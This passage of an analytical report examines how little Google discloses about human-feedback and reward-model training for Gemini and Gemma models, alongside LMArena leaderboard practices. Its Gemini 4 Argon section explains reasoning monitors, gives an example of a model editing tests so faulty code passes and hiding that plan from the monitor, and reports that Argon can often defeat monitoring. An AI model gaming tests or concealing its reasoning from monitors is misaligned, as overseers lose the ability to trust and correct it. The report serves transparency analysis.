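However, real versions of a model do differ, and when they do, new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the highest scorer. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, although their margins of error overlapped. LMArena considers it good for developers to use the site to find their best model. This is true if Arena's voters prefer the answers that are most useful elsewhere. If they overrate friendly answers with a lot of formatting, developers who choose the highest scorer will end up with the friendliest version, and new voters will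 prefer it too.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena that was customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer.

This probably had little effect on Gemma 3's score. Nearly all of Google's private versions were Gemini models, and Singh and colleagues saw only one test involving Gemma 3. Their data end before Gemma 4.

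### Access to Arena's data

Developers whose models appear more often on Arena also see more of its visitors' prompts, and those with their own API can collect every prompt sent to their models. To test how much Arena prompts help in training, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share from Arena. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-like prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks.

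LMArena replied that the result doesn't show how people would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, but the experiment still suggests that a model can get better at the kind of prompt found on Arena without improving much elsewhere.

It doesn't show that Google trained on the prompts it received through Arena. Google did train at least Gemma 2 on prompts from a related source, LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS is the group that published Arena's early rules.

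The two sides also disagreed about how much data open models receive, mostly because they used different categories. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting 8.8%. In the paper, fully open-source models receive 8.9% and models with only open weights receive another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena's reply doesn't dispute the estimates for Google, and says the site shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

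### Changes to Arena's rules

The March 2024 rules from LMSYS (2024) restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. In its reply, LMArena pointed to these rules as proof that it had no secret policy, but promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. By September 2025, it had done so, listed retired models publicly, and marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes came in.

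Arena's September 2025 rules still gave higher-scoring models a greater chance of appearing. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, typically gives all public models an equal chance, with exceptions such as new and leading models. This should reduce differences in access to data, depending on how often Arena uses the exceptions.

Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every private score permanently. Developers can still test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help improve their models.

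In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder and involve more coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates and corrects for both biases.

The Gemma scores of 19 June 2026 date from after this change. Gemma 3 had been on the site longer and probably collected many of its votes on the older, easier mix of prompts, so the difference in prompts could explain part of the 85-point gap.

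## What the later reports say and leave out

Google has published Gemma 4's Arena score but almost nothing about the human feedback used to train the model. The same is true of most models it has released since mid-2025, although the decline in detail has been uneven. In the Gemini 2.5 technical report, for instance, Google says much more about its reward model in the safety section than in the general section on post-training.

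### One phrase in several model cards

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 2.5 Flash* covers preference data in half a sentence, saying that the post-training data consisted of instruction-tuning examples "in addition to human preference and tool-use data". Google DeepMind used the same words for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for hard problems. Google repeated them for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its answers to questions from Stanford CRFM.

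Google DeepMind says the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025 gives more essential information than previous cards. That seems fair for the training data as a whole, because the card lists sources such as crawled web pages, licensed collections, Google's users and its workforce. But the card gives no more detail on feedback than before. It lists "human-preference data" as one of three types of post-training data, alongside instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data.

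The card has slightly more on reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Google DeepMind said it had trained Deep Think with "novel" techniques that could use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The card, published three months later, has nearly the same sentence about Gemini 3 Pro, without the word "novel", so methods that Google first reported for a specialised version may have become routine. Programs can check many such tasks, so the share of training that depends on raters may have shrunk, but Google gives no proportions.

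The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists two main risks, one of which is that the model may get worse over multi-turn conversations. An obvious remedy would be to have raters compare more long conversations, which Google had already oriented Gemma 2's reward model towards in 2024. Readers can't tell from the card whether Google collected more of these comparisons for Gemini 3 Pro and they weren't enough, or whether it collected few.

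In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the entries on training data and risk mitigation only refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google built the newer model on the older one, so much of this gain probably came from further training, which may or may not have included new human comparisons. The card does report detailed evaluation results, including a +0.02% change in the tone of the model's refusals.

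These references can form a chain. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so anyone looking up the newer model's architecture has to go on to the Gemini 3.6 Flash model card.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI commentator thezvi, the card has 14 pages and the safety report has 217. Little of this material is about training. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section on page 9.

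In thezvi's summary, the training section covers data filtering, monitoring during pretraining, post-training data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The methods "sound standard" to thezvi, who adds that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. The summary doesn't mention raters or reward models, though a summary could easily omit them.

The safety report is more specific about what Google tries to keep out of the reward. Argon reasons in text before it acts, and Google uses automatic monitors to check that text for signs of misbehaviour. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google says it avoids training directly against these monitors or using their output as a training signal.

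Suppose, for example, that Argon has to fix a bug and writes in its reasoning that it will change the tests so that the faulty code passes. A monitor catches this, and Google subtracts reward every time it happens. Argon can then avoid the penalty either by fixing the bug or by changing the tests without writing down the plan, and both earn the same reward. If training reinforces the second habit, Google can no longer rely on the monitor to catch it.

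Google says it instead uses what the monitors find to make its training environments harder to exploit. In the example, it could lock the test files, which would remove the opportunity to cheat without putting pressure on how the model writes its reasoning. But according to thezvi, Argon can often defeat the monitoring when it has a reason to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers. Thezvi adds that indirect pressure during training may be making monitoring harder.

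The Argon safety report also has a subsection on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task without doing what the user wanted. A model could learn to do this through reward hacking during training, for example. Google now reports tests for this likely symptom of a faulty reward, although it has become less open about the reward itself.

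### Gemma 4's similar approach

Aagnes and colleagues describe Gemma 4's post-training method in two sentences. They say it is similar to Gemma 3's, with the new thinking mode as a significant difference. The rest of their section covers data filtering and the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. The report mentions human raters as evaluators of finished models but doesn't mention reward models.

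The filters remove duplicates and examples that contain certain personal information, unsafe or toxic answers, or mistaken self-identification. Aagnes and colleagues also found that training on examples in which the model attributes claims to the text in its prompt, hedges or refuses made it more factual without making it worse at other things.

This passage probably describes the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Removing toxic answers makes sense if the policy will imitate them, but it makes less sense for preference data, which need some bad answers. Google doesn't say whether it treated the two kinds of data differently.

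Google also doesn't say whether the reward model was given the thinking mode's reasoning along with the answer, or only the answer, a question that didn't come up for earlier Gemma models. If it was given both, the policy might learn to write reasoning that looks careful to a rater. If it was given only the answer, any reasoning is acceptable as long as the answer scores well, even reasoning that contradicts the answer.

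The list of core contributors is slight evidence of continuity, since it includes most of the WARM team as well as Sessa and Dadashi, *BOND*'s first two authors. They may have worked on something else for Gemma 4.

### What the EU summaries add

In the summary of training content that EU law requires, Google says Gemma 4's post-training data included "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data".

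This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google may not have written the sentence with Gemma in mind. The same sentence appears in Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, dated four weeks earlier, and in almost the same form in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. Much of the two summaries is identical, including a doubled "to" in a sentence about web crawlers. The Gemma summary also lists video among the pretraining data, while Aagnes and colleagues mention web documents, code, images and audio. Their list may be incomplete, or Google may have copied the description from Gemini without adapting it.

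Even so, Google made the statement under a legal duty, and it fits a post-training approach like Gemma 3's. Google probably used at least some human preferences to train Gemma 4.

The template has headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but none for human ratings. Google put its sentence on preference data in a box for "other relevant characteristics" of the training data. A provider can complete the template without giving the number of comparisons or describing the instructions it gave raters.

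The same description of preference data can also cover very different models. The Gemini 3 Pro family includes at least eight models, including two for images, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and judging whether a picture matches a description is a different task from judging medical advice.

#### Chats with Gemini

The most useful new information is about training on users' chats. When Manyika and Hsiao described the Gemini app in 2024, they did not say which parts of training used people's chats. In both EU summaries, Google says that it trains AI models on data from its products, such as chats with Gemini Apps, subject to its terms and privacy policies, and to users' consent where the law requires it. The Gemini 3 Pro model card also lists users' interactions with the model as part of the training dataset.

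Google doesn't say what the chats were for, and what it has written fits three possible uses. Suppose a user asks Gemini for a polite letter to a landlord, complains that the first draft is too stiff and then accepts the second. Google could use only the request, having the policy write new answers to it and raters compare them. It could use the accepted draft as an example for supervised fine-tuning. It could also record that the user preferred the second draft to the first, in which case the user would have done a rater's work without knowing it.

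The third use would have its own biases. A user may accept a friendly but wrong answer about tenancy law at once, because people often ask about things they can't check. Paid raters have the same problem, but a developer can give them more time or find some with legal training.

#### Data from the workforce

In both summaries, Google's "other sources" are datasets that it acquires or generates in the course of business, or gets "directly from its workforce". Google says it doesn't employ GlobalLogic's raters, so their ratings may not count as workforce data. They could instead count as data that Google acquires, or as part of the private datasets it obtains from third parties. Google describes those private datasets only by subject, listing areas that include educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics.

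Google says it trains its models for a breadth of languages, including the official languages of the EU, but this refers to the training data overall. The preference data could still be entirely in English, as they were for Gemma 1 and 2.

### Google's reasons for withholding details

Google gave some reasons when Stanford CRFM assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro for its transparency index in December 2025. It earned 5 of the 20 points for training data. Several of the missing points concern human feedback:

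- Asked who had produced new human data, Google declined for safety and security reasons. It said that details about training data can help attackers reconstruct, infer or manipulate the data.
- Asked for its instructions to the people who produce data, Google cited Partnership on AI's advice to give workers verified instructions. The reviewers had wanted the instructions themselves.
- Asked about workers' pay, location and protections, it described the same guidelines.
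- Asked about the size and languages of its data, it replied that it doesn't disclose them and gave no reason.

Google did earn a point for naming the stages of development, and the last of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The security argument is strongest for web pages. An attacker who knows that Google trains on a certain site can plant misleading text there. Similarly, someone who knows which vendor supplies the ratings could apply for a job there and deliberately choose bad answers. But it's hard to see how an attacker could use the total number of comparisons or how often raters agreed.

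Google gave a different reason for not disclosing the amount of computation used in training. It said the figures could reveal its approach to competitors, especially in combination with other details. The same reasoning would apply to the size of a reward model or the learning algorithm, which a competitor could copy, but Google has published a rough reward model size for Gemma 2 and two algorithms for Gemma 3. It may consider the open models less sensitive than Gemini, but that alone wouldn't explain why it published so much less for Gemma 4, which is also open.

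Google has also applied the security argument inconsistently. In its answers to Stanford's voluntary questionnaire, it declined on security grounds to name the products that supplied usage data for training. Seven months later, in the legally required EU summary for Gemini 3 Pro, it named Gemini Apps as one example, which is still far short of the list Stanford had asked for.

### What each document discloses

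The table compares Google's main accounts of its feedback and reward models. "No" means that the document doesn't give the information.

| | Gemini 1.0 | Gemma 1 and 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro card | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Vendors, licensed and synthetic | One public source, for Gemma 2 | No | Conversations with and between models | No | No |
| How Google sampled answers | Only that it matters | No | No | "Representative sample" | No | No |
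| Number of comparisons | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Language of preference data | No | English | No | No | No | No |
| Agreement between raters | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Size of reward model | No | About ten times the policy, for Gemma 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Averaging of reward models | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning algorithm | No | REINFORCE variant for Gemma 1 | BOND and WARP | No | No | No |

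The two EU summaries wouldn't fill these gaps. Google says Gemma 4's post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, which may include the averaging of reward models and the learning algorithm, but it doesn't say which parts stayed the same.

None of the documents, even those that are otherwise the most open, give the number of comparisons or the agreement between raters. Google's earlier reports also omitted these figures, so their absence now is not evidence of a change in practice. The documents mention the reward model's size only for Gemma 2 and averaging only for Gemma 3. Nothing in them indicates that Google stopped using a very large reward model after Gemma 2 or stopped averaging after Gemma 3, though the table alone could give that impression. Google could have averaged several very large reward models for both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

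### Why an omission is weak evidence

The omission of a method from a report is stronger evidence that Google didn't use it if Google would probably have mentioned it otherwise. Suppose someone believes there is an 80% chance that Google used weight-averaged reward models for Gemma 4. In a report with two sentences on method, there might be only a 20% chance that Google would mention these models if it had used them. Finding no mention should then lower the estimate only to 76%. If the report were so thorough that the chance of a mention was 90%, the estimate should fall to 29%.

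Google sometimes left details out of one document but included them in another. The December 2023 version of the Gemini 1.0 report mentions a multi-headed reward model, but the revised sections on post-training and safety don't. Gemma 4's preference data are missing from the technical report but appear in the EU summary. Someone who read only the document with the omission could have wrongly concluded that Google didn't use the method or the data.

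An omission is also poor evidence that nothing changed. Google presented Gemma 1.1 as an update of the same models as Gemma 1.0, even though it had switched from REINFORCE to BOND. A word like "similar" could still apply if Gemma 4 involved a change that large, or if its reward model was trained on comparisons in 30 languages instead of one.
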